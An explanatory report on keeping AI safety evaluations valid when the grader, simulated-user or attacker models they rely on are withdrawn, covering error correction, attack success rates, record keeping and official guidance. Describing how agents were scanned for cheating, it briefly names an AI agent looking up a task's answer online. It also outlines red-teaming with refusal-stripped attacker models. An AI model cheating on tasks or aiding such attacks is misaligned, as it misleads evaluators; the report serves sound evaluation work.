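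Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger error in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler had two graders mark the answers, then corrected each grader's results using the same error rates for both models. The corrected results showed Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with the other. The uncorrected results were wrong by less, showing Gemma about 12 or 13 points behind. Both graders were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's.

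The remedy is to label some answers from each assistant. Fiedler had the most success with a method called PPI++, which starts from those labels and uses the grader to adjust them:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate on new answers − flag rate on labelled answers)

Suppose people find that 6% of 200 labelled answers are harmful. The grader flags 9% of those 200 and 8% of another 1,000 answers from the same assistant. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 6% + (8% − 9%) = 5%. The method chooses a smaller λ for a poor grader, so the human labels count for more. In the biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead.

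A weak grader makes any correction less reliable. The graders behind *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is only 0.457 for these graders, so it more than doubles any error in the flag rate. The benchmark therefore compares systems against a fixed reference and does not treat the unsafe rates as exact.

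A flag rate of zero can be even less informative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for business agents, points out that without human labels, a result of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate, since the grader may be missing everything.

### If the old grader is already gone

An evaluator who used gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which closed in October, can still do much of this work with the saved answers and labels. The new grader can score the same answers, and McNemar's test can compare its labels with the stored ones. People can also label the answers now to estimate the old grader's sensitivity and specificity for that run. But if the evaluator saved only one label per answer, they cannot measure how often the old grader would have given the same answer different labels.

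Random noise would add about as many flags as it removed, so it can't explain a split as uneven as 35 to 5. An even split, like the one in Zhou and colleagues' refusal labels, is harder to interpret because it could be noise, or the graders could differ on particular kinds of answers in ways that cancel out.

This reasoning fails if the evaluator saved only the answers that the old grader flagged. Some of those flags were probably due to chance, so even an identical grader would flag fewer of them the second time.

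If a grader's repeated scores are saved before it is withdrawn, an evaluator can still measure its noise afterwards. During the work for *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4. The model had already scored each Brazilian essay three times, so the study could still measure its consistency and show that Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient. The study had no usable Sonnet 4 scores for the English essays, which were due to be scored next. An evaluator whose grader is still available can prepare by having it score the stored answers three times now and keeping every label, even before choosing a replacement.

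## Replacing a simulated user or an attacker model

A simulated user or attacker model writes part of the conversation, so the evaluator has to run the test again with the replacement to compare the two. Stored answers are enough to compare two graders.

In Petri, for example, an evaluator can rescore a saved audit with another judge model, according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, but must run a new audit to change the auditor.

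An evaluator can use stored conversations for a cheap first check of a new simulated user. In the test with the retired man, the evaluator can give the new simulated user the opening turns of 50 old conversations and ask for the next message in each. If it often mentions the caller "from the bank" too early, or stops writing as the customer, the evaluator can reject it before paying for full runs. The check can't predict how often the assistant will warn the man about the scam.

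### One agent, seven simulated customers

The best evidence on how a replacement affects results comes from customer-service tests rather than safety tests. In the τ-bench family of tests, an AI agent handles requests such as returning a parcel, while another model plays the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 of these tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. Across the seven models tested in that role, the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%.

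Each simulated customer did each task only once, so part of that range is due to chance. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was 15.2 points, whereas sampling error alone would typically have produced a gap of about six points if all seven customers had been equally easy to serve.

Two of the seven were GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI is shutting down in January, and GPT-5.4 mini, a newer small model from the same company. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed with each.

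| Area | Tasks | Completed with GPT-4.1 mini | Completed with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 108 (94.7%) | 102 (89.5%) |
| Airline | 50 | 40 (80.0%) | 32 (64.0%) |
| Retail | 114 | 82 (71.9%) | 67 (58.8%) |
| Banking | 97 | 40 (41.2%) | 44 (45.4%) |
| Average of the four areas | | 72.0% | 64.4% |

Anyone who saw only the two averages would conclude that the agent had got worse. For the retail tasks, the standard error of the difference is

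√[(0.719 × 0.281 + 0.588 × 0.412)/114] = 0.062

so the fall of about 13 points has a 95% interval from 1 to 25 points. The fall in the average, 7.6 points, has an interval from 1 to 14. Both falls are probably real, but their size is very uncertain. These intervals treat the two sets of runs as independent. Comparing them task by task would probably narrow the intervals, since a hard task is hard with either customer.

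GPT-5.4 mini ran with high reasoning effort, while GPT-4.1 mini has no reasoning mode. A different effort setting might have produced a smaller or larger fall.

Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated customers followed their instructions. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into four to eight rules and then graded the conversations against them. GPT-4.1 mini followed all its rules in 75.2% of conversations. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did so in only 59.9% and cost more than twice as much per conversation. Gemma 31B, an open-weight model, reached 84.5%, second only to Gemini 3.5 Flash at 86.4%. Gemma's result supports using an open-weight model to simulate customers.

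The success rate is a poor way to find such problems. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken at least one rule. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to request. This lowered the agent's success rate by only about four points on average, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call, so the test it passed was easier.

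In a safety evaluation, the same fault could change the result much more. If the retired man mentions the caller in his first message, the test measures whether the assistant recognises a scam he has described, rather than whether it would have asked why he was moving his savings.

It also isn't safe to choose a replacement just because it gives the same average score. The agent averaged 72.0% whether the simulated user was GPT-4.1 mini or Gemma 26B, a smaller open-weight model. But with Gemma, the agent completed 95 telecom tasks instead of 108, and did slightly better in the other three areas.

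The rule-breaking figures also have weaknesses, because the same model wrote the rules and graded them, and only one person checked a sample. A separate check of telecom conversations, done without a grader model, found 54 cases in which the customer had failed to take a required action. In 23 of those, Claude had marked every rule as passed.

### Simulated users and real people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran each simulated customer three times on 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

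| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

Changing the simulated user from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the agent's score by about nine points, whereas changing it from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4 mini lowered a different agent's score. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a newer simulated user will shift the score in a particular direction. The researchers had also considered Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the original τ-bench paper used, but Anthropic had retired it in October 2025.

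The effect isn't always so large. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test of agents that talk to users, describes the variation between its simulated users as minimal, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Even so, GPT-5.5 scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user and 44.5 with GPT-5. A five-point change may not matter for a rough comparison of agents, but it would matter to a company that releases an assistant only if it scores at least 40.

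If simulated users disagree, the obvious test is to compare them with people. Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, with difficulty measured by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. By design, the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which looks fairly close.

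The simulated customer led to errors in both directions, which the average doesn't show. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Some of the first gap may come from how the researchers sorted the tasks, because an agent that can do a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. Sorting can't explain the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, whereas a single simulated customer gives one figure for both groups.

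A larger study suggests that simulated users are too easy to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models acting as the user, up to 77.8% of the time. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked one person for a name and postcode, the whole reply was "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished that task in three turns instead of eight.

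The researchers combined measures of behaviour, task success and user ratings into a score from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulated user scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. The human participants were Americans who were themselves playing a part, so a real user, such as a frightened pensioner, might differ from the simulated users even more.

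Rewriting the prompt may not fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also expressed far too much doubt, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues used a narrower instruction to limit politeness, which reduced the gap for the groups that the simulation had represented worst. An evaluator adjusting a new simulated user to imitate the old one should change one habit at a time and check the others after each change.

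If the evaluator only wants to continue a series of results, it is enough for the new simulated user to match the old one. To make a claim about real customers, the evaluator also has to test the agents with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people play the user in a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area, then reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order. The evaluator can reuse those conversations when the model behind the next simulated user is shut down.

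### An attack success rate belongs to a pair

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model under attack, so a statement like "attacks succeed on 30% of requests" is incomplete unless it also describes the attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of the chance of success under stated conditions, including the attacker's information and resources. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare those underlying chances.

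Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each. Attackers with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, generally succeeded more often. Their success fell sharply once the target scored higher than they did. For a typical target, the fitted curve is

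logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where a and t are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, and logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)].

Suppose an assistant scores 0.80. The curve predicts that an attacker with the same score will succeed on about 31% of requests, or 62 of the 200 in the fraud test. An attacker that scores 0.70 would succeed on about 15%, or 30 requests. Replacing the stronger attacker with the weaker one would therefore make the assistant look about twice as safe. The curve can indicate the direction of the change, but it can't be used to correct old results because individual targets vary. Several early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores suggest.

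The choice of attacker also mattered more than that of the grader that guides it during an attack. When Panfilov and colleagues used a different grader, the success rate over 25 attempts hardly changed.

Safety-trained models typically refuse to act as attackers, so the researchers first removed the refusals from theirs. Their results therefore don't cover a replacement that is more capable but refuses more often. Suppose the old attacker succeeded on 60 of the 200 fraud requests, or 30%. The new one refuses to attack on 50 requests and succeeds on 45 of the other 150, which is also 30%. If the evaluator's code counts the 50 refusals as failed attacks, the rate falls to 22.5%. Leaving them out keeps the rate at 30%, but the attacker has probably refused the worst requests, so that figure comes from a milder test. The evaluator should publish the number of refusals next to either rate.

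The number of attempts has to stay the same too. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed about 98% of the time. With 100 attempts, the figure is 63%. If an evaluator makes fewer attempts because the new attacker costs more, the assistant will appear safer.

*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed, 2026) used eight attacker models on the same two targets. An attack succeeded if the target's answer contradicted or went beyond a source text, so the attacks tested reliability, not compliance with harmful requests. Each figure comes from 1,500 questions.

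| Attacker | Success against Llama 3.1 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Command R | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 10.3% | 13.0% |

The larger Llama model looked more reliable with six of the eight attackers, and the smaller one did with the other two. Most of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but the gap with Phi-3.5 mini as the attacker probably isn't. Changing the attacker might therefore change which of two assistants looks safer, as well as how safe both look. Phi-3.5 mini is also one of the smallest of the eight, so general ability doesn't always predict which model is the best attacker.

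*ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a tool for testing command-line agents, reports a much larger gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 13.0 for harm and risk when tested with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR. The attacker isn't the only difference between the tools, since Petri's auditor makes up the results of the agent's actions, while ANCHOR lets the agent act in a live environment. When Petri was given a stronger auditor model and ANCHOR's tasks, Haiku still scored only 12.9. The difference must therefore come from something else, such as ANCHOR's specially trained attacker or its software, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

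None of these studies compares a hosted attacker with its direct successor, though many evaluators will have to switch from one to the other. Published comparisons of this kind seem to be rare.

The strongest available attacker isn't always the best replacement. The documentation for the *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework* warns that an auditor that is too strong can give even safe models bad scores, which hides the differences between them. If the new attacker succeeds on 99% of requests against one assistant and 98% against another, the evaluator learns that both are vulnerable but learns little about which is safer.

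Losing access to the attacker model matters less if it wrote its prompts in advance. In Alotaibi and colleagues' set-up, the attackers never saw the targets' answers, so an evaluator could send the saved prompts to a later model without the attacker. An attacker that adapts to each refusal produces prompts suited to the assistant it is attacking. Replaying those prompts against another assistant tests whether old attacks still work, but will probably give a lower success rate than a new attack would.

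### Overlap runs

The evaluator can run the old and new helper models against a reference model that hasn't changed, to separate the effect of the new helper from a change in the assistant. These overlap runs serve the same purpose as a bridging study for graders.

1. Choose at least two reference models, one clearly safer than the other. Open-weight models with saved files and settings are best, because no provider can change them.
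2. Keep the tasks, the helper's instructions, and the limits on turns and attempts the same.
3. Run the old helper several times on every task with each reference model, and save the full conversations.
4. Do the same with the new helper.
5. Have one grader score all the conversations. Count separately those in which the helper refused, broke its instructions or forgot its role.

Only the third step has a deadline. An evaluator who uses GPT-4.1 mini as a simulated user should spend the remaining 40 days running it against the reference models. The new helper's runs and the grading can wait until February if the reference models and the grader will still be available then.

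The turn limit may also affect a comparison. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to test versions of GPT-4.1 trained on differently filtered data. In 30-turn conversations, the version trained with the paper's own filter scored slightly better than the version trained on unfiltered data, at 2.91 against 2.95 on a scale where 10 is worst. In 10-turn conversations, it scored slightly worse. These differences are tiny and may be noise, but an evaluator who changed the auditor and the turn limit together couldn't tell which change had affected the scores.

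The scoring code is also worth checking before the new runs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's scoring function resets the customer database to work out the correct result and doesn't restore it afterwards. This causes no trouble in τ-bench's own software, but Chen's software scored each conversation later, so it read the correct solution instead of what the agent had done. Fixing this lowered the success rate across 4,320 conversations from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent came first. Two simple tests guard against such errors by checking that a conversation in which the agent does nothing fails and that the correct solution passes.

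Running each scenario several times makes the comparison more precise. With 200 scenarios and a success rate near 70%, one run per scenario gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points on the difference between two helpers. Five runs per scenario, or 1,000 conversations, reduce it to about four. For each reference model, the simulated user's side of those conversations would cost about $6 with GPT-4.1 mini and $14 with GPT-5.4 mini at the prices in *UserProxyBench*, though the tested model's side may cost much more.

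The invented figures below are the share of conversations in which the assistant warned the customer, across a larger set of scenarios like the retired man's.

| Assistant | Old simulated user | New simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker reference | 60% | 72% |
| Stronger reference | 85% | 88% |
| This year's assistant | Not run | 90% |

Suppose the stronger reference is last year's assistant, and the company published that assistant's score of 85% at the time. Comparing that with this year's 90% would suggest a five-point improvement. When both assistants are tested with the same simulated user, the improvement is two points, which could easily be noise.

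The company can't fix the old trend line by subtracting a constant, because the new simulated user added 12 points to one reference's score and 3 to the other's. Nobody knows how many it added to this year's assistant's score. The company should publish the two columns as separate series, name the simulated user for each, and compare assistants only within a column. If the old simulated user is no longer available, the company can still rerun last year's assistant with the new simulated user, as long as that assistant is available.

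Results from the same testing tool don't necessarily belong in the same series. *Alignment Forecasting* used GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge in Petri, while *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles, with its own scenarios and scoring rules. Both report Petri scores from 1 to 10, but the scores can't be compared directly.

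## What a safety claim still supports after a helper model is gone

A replacement grader, attacker or simulated user lets an evaluator continue testing, but published safety reports still contain results that depended on the old model. Someone who reviews such a report after that model is shut down has to work out which of its claims people can still check. For example, a claim that the assistant wrote a fake tax letter is much easier to check than a claim that no attack succeeded.

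### "The assistant did this"

An existence claim is a claim that the tested model did a particular harmful thing at least once. If the evaluator kept the transcript, a reviewer can still check the claim after the grader and attacker models are gone. For example, they can recognize a fake tax letter without the grader, and the attacker's prompts are in the transcript.

The transcript has to be complete, though, because a reviewer who sees only the letter can't tell whether the attacker asked for it as a sample for a bank's fraud-awareness course. Even a complete transcript doesn't show how often this happens, since the letter may have been the only one in 10,000 attempts.

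If the evaluator kept only the grader's labels, the claim depends on a grader that nobody can check any more. In Schwinn and colleagues' study, people judged only about 22% of the flagged answers to be harmful. At that rate, a single flag without the answer's text is probably a false alarm. Twenty flags would include at least one harmful answer 99% of the time if the grader's mistakes were independent, but they may not be. The grader could make the same mistake on twenty garbled replies to the same odd string of characters.

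### "Fewer than 6% of answers are harmful"

Suppose a grader flagged 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers, and the company reported that it had met its limit of 6%. After the grader shuts down, it is still true that the grader flagged 5%. But the flag rate alone doesn't show whether fewer than 6% of the answers were harmful, because the grader may have missed harmful answers or flagged harmless ones. A bridging study can connect the old figure to a new grader. If nobody ran one before the shutdown, people can read the stored answers.

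People can check the company's claim without a grader by reading a random sample of the answers. If they read 300 and find ten harmful ones, the rate is 3.3%, with a 95% upper limit of about 5.6%, which would support the claim. At a minute per answer, this would take five hours. If they found 15 harmful answers, the upper limit would be about 7.6%, and they would have to read more.

The reviewer can't do this if the company saved only the 50 flagged answers. Reading those would reveal false alarms, which could only lower the estimate. The harmful answers the grader missed, which could push the rate over 6%, would be gone.

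In a test with a simulated user, the rate may also not apply to a customer who gives less away.

### "This assistant is safer than that one"

If one grader labelled both assistants' answers to the same prompts before it shut down, a reviewer can still compare the labels prompt by prompt. Some of the grader's mistakes won't change which assistant has the higher rate of harmful answers. For example, if the grader missed half of the harmful answers from each assistant, true rates of 8% and 4% would appear as 4% and 2%. But a grader may be much worse at marking one model's answers, as Fiedler found, so the reviewer also needs human labels for some answers from each assistant.

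A comparison with last year's result fails if last year's report gives only a percentage from a closed grader. Even a bridging study on other models' answers can't show how a new grader would have scored last year's assistant.

Saved results let people check parts of a ranking after the models are gone. Sarkar's study ranked eight open-weight models by how consistently they analysed the same prompt, then drew 10,000 random sets of prompts from the saved results and ranked the models again for each set. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the rankings, but the top model stayed first in only 68%, partly because its score was based on just three prompts. The data therefore support a claim about which model was least consistent, but not about which was most consistent.

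None of this required a request to a withdrawn model. Sarkar also compared the 293 saved outputs with the correct answers and found that the models had recovered 86% of the marked items on average. One model is missing from part of the analysis because Sarkar tested it before adding the option to save raw outputs. Only one of the seven claims and assumptions Sarkar audited this way remained strongly supported.

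### "No attack succeeded"

An absence claim goes out of date even if the evaluator saves everything and every model stays available, because it describes what one attacker failed to do. The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to their attacks shows how quickly this can happen. For a typical assistant that scores 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, the curve predicts these success rates:

| Attacker's score | Predicted success rate |
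|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 4% |
| 0.80 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 65% |

With the weakest of these attackers, more than a third of 50-request tests would end without a successful attack. The company could then truthfully report that no attack had succeeded. Two years later, someone with a much better attacker might succeed on most of the same requests, even though nobody had changed the assistant. Individual models vary a lot around the curve, so it can't be used to predict when a particular claim will stop holding.

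The claim depends on the grader as well. As Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, points out, almost every paper on these attacks reports a success rate that an automated judge assigned. If the judge flags none of N requests, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

upper limit = (1 − 0.05^(1/N)) / s

where s is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches. For 200 requests and a perfect judge, the limit is 1.5%. If the judge catches only one success in five, the limit is 7.4%. The reviewer needs human labels to estimate s. Both figures apply only to the attacker in the test.

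A more durable version of the claim would be: "In March 2026, this attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 200 requests, and people who read a sample of the answers found no successes." This version stays true whatever happens later, and readers can see that it doesn't cover next year's attackers.

### What to save before the shutdown

For each item, the table gives the check that it makes possible after the helper model has gone.

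| What to save | What someone can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Every answer from the tested model, flagged or not | Re-score the answers with a new grader, or have people read them |
| Whole conversations, with background instructions and tool results | Judge how the attacker got a harmful answer, or try the same attack again |
| The grader's raw replies | Find answers that the code mislabelled, and cases where the grader refused to grade |
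| Several grades per answer from the old grader | Measure how often it contradicted itself |
| Instructions for every helper model | Give a replacement the same job |
| Settings, including limits on turns and attempts | Judge whether a later test was as hard |
| Exact model names, providers and dates | Check whether the run coincided with a known fault, such as Anthropic's in August 2025 |
| Failed requests and unscored items | Recalculate the rate with a different rule for missing grades |
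| A human-labelled sample | Measure the mistakes of the old grader and of any new one |

People can label the stored answers years later, but everything else on the list has to come from the original run or from the old helper model while it still works.

The exact wording of the grader's instructions is easy to neglect. *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim) cites earlier work in which changes of style alone shifted the share of harmful answers that safety graders missed by up to 0.24. For 50 harmful answers, that would be up to 12 more or fewer missed. A reviewer who has only a summary of the instructions, such as "we asked the model whether the answer was harmful", can't rule out a difference of this size.

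Saved transcripts, unlike pass/fail results alone, also let people look for problems that the original grader wasn't instructed to find. NIST has searched transcripts for cheating, such as an AI agent finding the answer to a task online. It used Inspect to build a system in which language models read transcripts and score them against a list of known ways to cheat, with an extra category for anything new.

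### When saving everything isn't possible

The answers that most need checking are often the most dangerous to keep. If a tested model gives working instructions for a weapon, the evaluator shouldn't publish them and may not want to store them on an ordinary office computer. The evaluator could keep an encrypted copy and let approved reviewers read it on site.

The evaluator can also publish a hash of the transcript file on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. A later reviewer can recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the transcript since then, but a match doesn't prove that the tested model wrote the text.

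If a test uses real customers' messages, the evaluator may have to delete them because they contain personal data. It is best to replace names and account numbers before running the test, so that the evaluator can keep exactly the text the grader saw. Replacing them afterwards is riskier, because a new grader would be marking slightly different answers than the first grader did.

Providers' terms also limit what an evaluator can do when a hosted grader is about to close. If the evaluator has the grader label 20,000 answers and then trains an open-weight copy on the labels, that could breach a ban on developing competing products, such as the one in Anthropic's terms. The evaluator should get written permission first, and should also check whether the terms allow it to publish the grader's raw replies.

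A partial release can still be useful. The data for *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, include each prompt and answer, the raw replies of seven graders, and the labels that code extracted from those replies. The code release gives the graders' exact versions, instructions and settings. Outsiders can therefore rerun the seven graders and check that the code read their replies correctly. But the researchers withheld the reference grader's instructions and the process for regenerating its labels, so outsiders can compare the seven graders with the published reference labels but can't repeat the procedure that produced them.

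For a service that is closing, outsiders can sometimes save scores for everyone, as Hartmann and colleagues did with Perspective.

### What providers offer after a shutdown

OpenAI offers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown only "in some cases". Its deprecations page gives no price, no minimum or maximum period and no list of eligible models. The arrangement could suit a company that depends on GPT-4.1 for its release decisions and can pay for a few more months. It is much less useful to a reviewer, who may need to grade only 300 answers and isn't the customer with the contract.

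A reviewer of results from such an arrangement should ask for evidence that the model still behaves as it did before the shutdown. If the evaluator saved the model's replies to the prompt "x" before then, they can use log probability tracking to compare those replies with new ones. The model may now run on different hardware, so the evaluator should also regrade some stored answers to see whether any difference affects the labels.

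Anthropic has made a broader promise to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One stated purpose is to be able to make past models available again. For an evaluator who graded with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this means the model still exists and someone could in principle run it.

Anthropic's promise doesn't give outsiders the right to use a retired model. Its deprecation documentation acknowledges that "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". The company hopes to make past models publicly available "at some point", but gives no date. On 5 January 2026 it retired Claude Opus 3, the first of its models to go through the full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* again lists limits on research among the downsides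 of retiring models.

Preserved weights would be more useful if providers offered to run retired models to grade stored answers on request. For example, a regulator could send Anthropic 1,000 answers and the original instructions, and Anthropic could return the retired grader's labels without reopening the model to the public. The regulator would have to trust Anthropic to use the right weights and settings, which is a concern if the answers come from one of Anthropic's own assistants. The regulator could partly check this by including some answers that the old grader had already marked.

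Until a provider offers such a service, a reviewer should treat a preserved model as unavailable unless the provider agrees in writing to run it, though it still makes sense to ask.

### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the most direct guidance on grader records. It asks evaluators to keep separate logs for the tested model and the grader, and to "record the model version, provider, code commit hash, and all relevant protocol settings". (A commit hash identifies an exact version of the code.) It warns that without these details, people may not be able to interpret the logs or reproduce the results in the future. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* more briefly recommends recording "the model, settings, prompts and scoring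 methods used".

Neither wording makes clear that "the model" includes the grader, so an evaluator could record the assistant's exact snapshot, write only "GPT-4o" for the grader and believe the record was complete. The Network asks evaluators who compare models to use the same graders for all of them, but it does not say what to do when a provider withdraws the grader.

The Network's guidance also leaves out much of safety testing. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It excludes attacks and automated refusal tests too. The fraud test with 200 requests therefore falls outside the guidance, although the guidance's advice on logs would suit that test well.

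The Network recommends numbering the versions of an evaluation and changing the first number when the design changes significantly. It doesn't specify whether replacing a grader counts as a significant change. Replacing a grader should count, because readers will probably assume that results from versions 1.3 and 1.4 are comparable.

The US draft guidance NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary and was open for public comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results would let a reviewer compare two graders answer by answer. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat them instead as a prerequisite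 for meaningful safety evaluation of agents. Using transcripts in their own work on τ-bench, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have shown.

The European Union's code of practice is stricter but applies to fewer companies. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. According to the Network, Appendix 3 requires these providers' evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Internal validity roughly means that the result comes from what the evaluator meant to test, and external validity that it holds outside the test. An unnoticed change of grader threatens internal validity.

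The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also says that companies signing the code recognise "the importance of continuously assessing" how well their safety measures work. This is the right approach to a claim that testing found no problem. A company that reported no successful attacks in 2025 should be able to show what happened when it tried newer attackers in 2026.

Evaluation software such as UK AISI's Inspect can keep some of the records, but if the evaluator entered a model alias, the log may not show which snapshot did the grading.

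### Declaring the grader in advance

Even if it keeps perfect records, a company could try several graders and report only the one that approves its assistant. A grader's approaching shutdown makes this easier because it gives the company a good reason to try replacements.

*SURE*, presented by Han, Jung and Lee at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a procedure that limits this freedom. It helps companies that update an assistant check whether the new version has brought back old failures. The company fixes the test set and declares its "judge policy", the rules for how graders supply the labels. It then compares the two versions' answers to each prompt with an exact statistical test. Depending on the result, it releases the update, blocks it or escalates the decision.

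Suppose the old and new versions answer the 200 fraud requests. According to the declared grader, the new version complies with 14 requests that the old one refused, and refuses four that the old one complied with. If the versions were equally safe, the chance that at least 14 of the 18 changes would be from refusal to compliance is about 1.5%. A company that blocks an update when this chance is below 5% would block this one. Another grader might count 11 changes for the worse and seven for the better, in which case the chance would be 24% and the update would pass.

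Han and colleagues tried 12 single-grader policies on ten pairs of models, and a paired test blocked the update in 56 of the 120 decisions. The choice of test mattered far less than the choice of grader. A different paired test gave the same result in 95 of 96 comparisons. But no pair was blocked under more than 11 of the 12 policies, so the 56 blocks must be spread over at least six pairs. A company could therefore have got either decision on at least six of the ten updates by choosing a different grader.

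Declaring a grader doesn't make it a good one. Five people labelled 300 cases without seeing the graders' verdicts, and agreed closely with one another (0.823 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Comparing the graders with these labels showed that some were consistent but uninformative. For example, a grader that calls every answer safe would be perfectly consistent but would approve every update.

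Escalation is particularly useful while a company is changing graders, because the company doesn't have to treat either grader's result as final. It could declare in advance that if the old and new graders lead to different decisions, people will read all the answers on which the two versions differ. In the example, that means reading 36 answers (two for each of the 18 prompts), plus any that only the second grader picked out.

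SURE also produces a short "audit card" with the counts, the assumptions about the graders, how much the decision depends on the choice of test, and the comparison with human labels. A reviewer could use the card to check the arithmetic years later, but would still need the answers themselves to check the labels.

A company should also decide in advance when it will change a grader's threshold. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of a safety grader that helps train other models, the rule is to repeat the tests after a grader update and keep the old threshold as long as it still meets the original standard. For one update, choosing the best threshold again would have lowered it to 0.86 because of one or two test items, loosening the check for no good reason.

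The same study shows how easily new work can come to depend on a model that will soon be shut down. Some of its comparison runs used gpt-4o-mini as a second grader. When the paper came out in November 2026, OpenAI had already announced that it would shut that model down on 14 January. Another comparison used WildGuard, an open-weight grader, so anyone with a copy of the weights will still be able to repeat it.

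### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask most of these questions in one meeting, preferably before the helper models shut down.

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Which exact model graded the answers, and which company ran it? | "GPT-4o", or "whatever was newest" |
| May I read 20 flagged answers and 20 that the grader passed? | "We kept only the scores" |
| When will each helper model shut down, and what have you saved? | "We'll choose a new one when requests start to fail" |
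| Did one grader mark both assistants' answers? | "The older figure comes from last year's report" |
| How do the grader's labels compare with people's? | "It gives the same label every time" |
| How many requests failed or went unscored? | "We counted those as safe" |
| Which attacker did you use, how many attempts did it get, and what have you tried since? | "Nobody has ever broken it" |
| When did you choose the grader and the limit? | "After we had seen the scores" |
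| If the old grader is still running somewhere, how do you know it is the same? | "It has the same name" |
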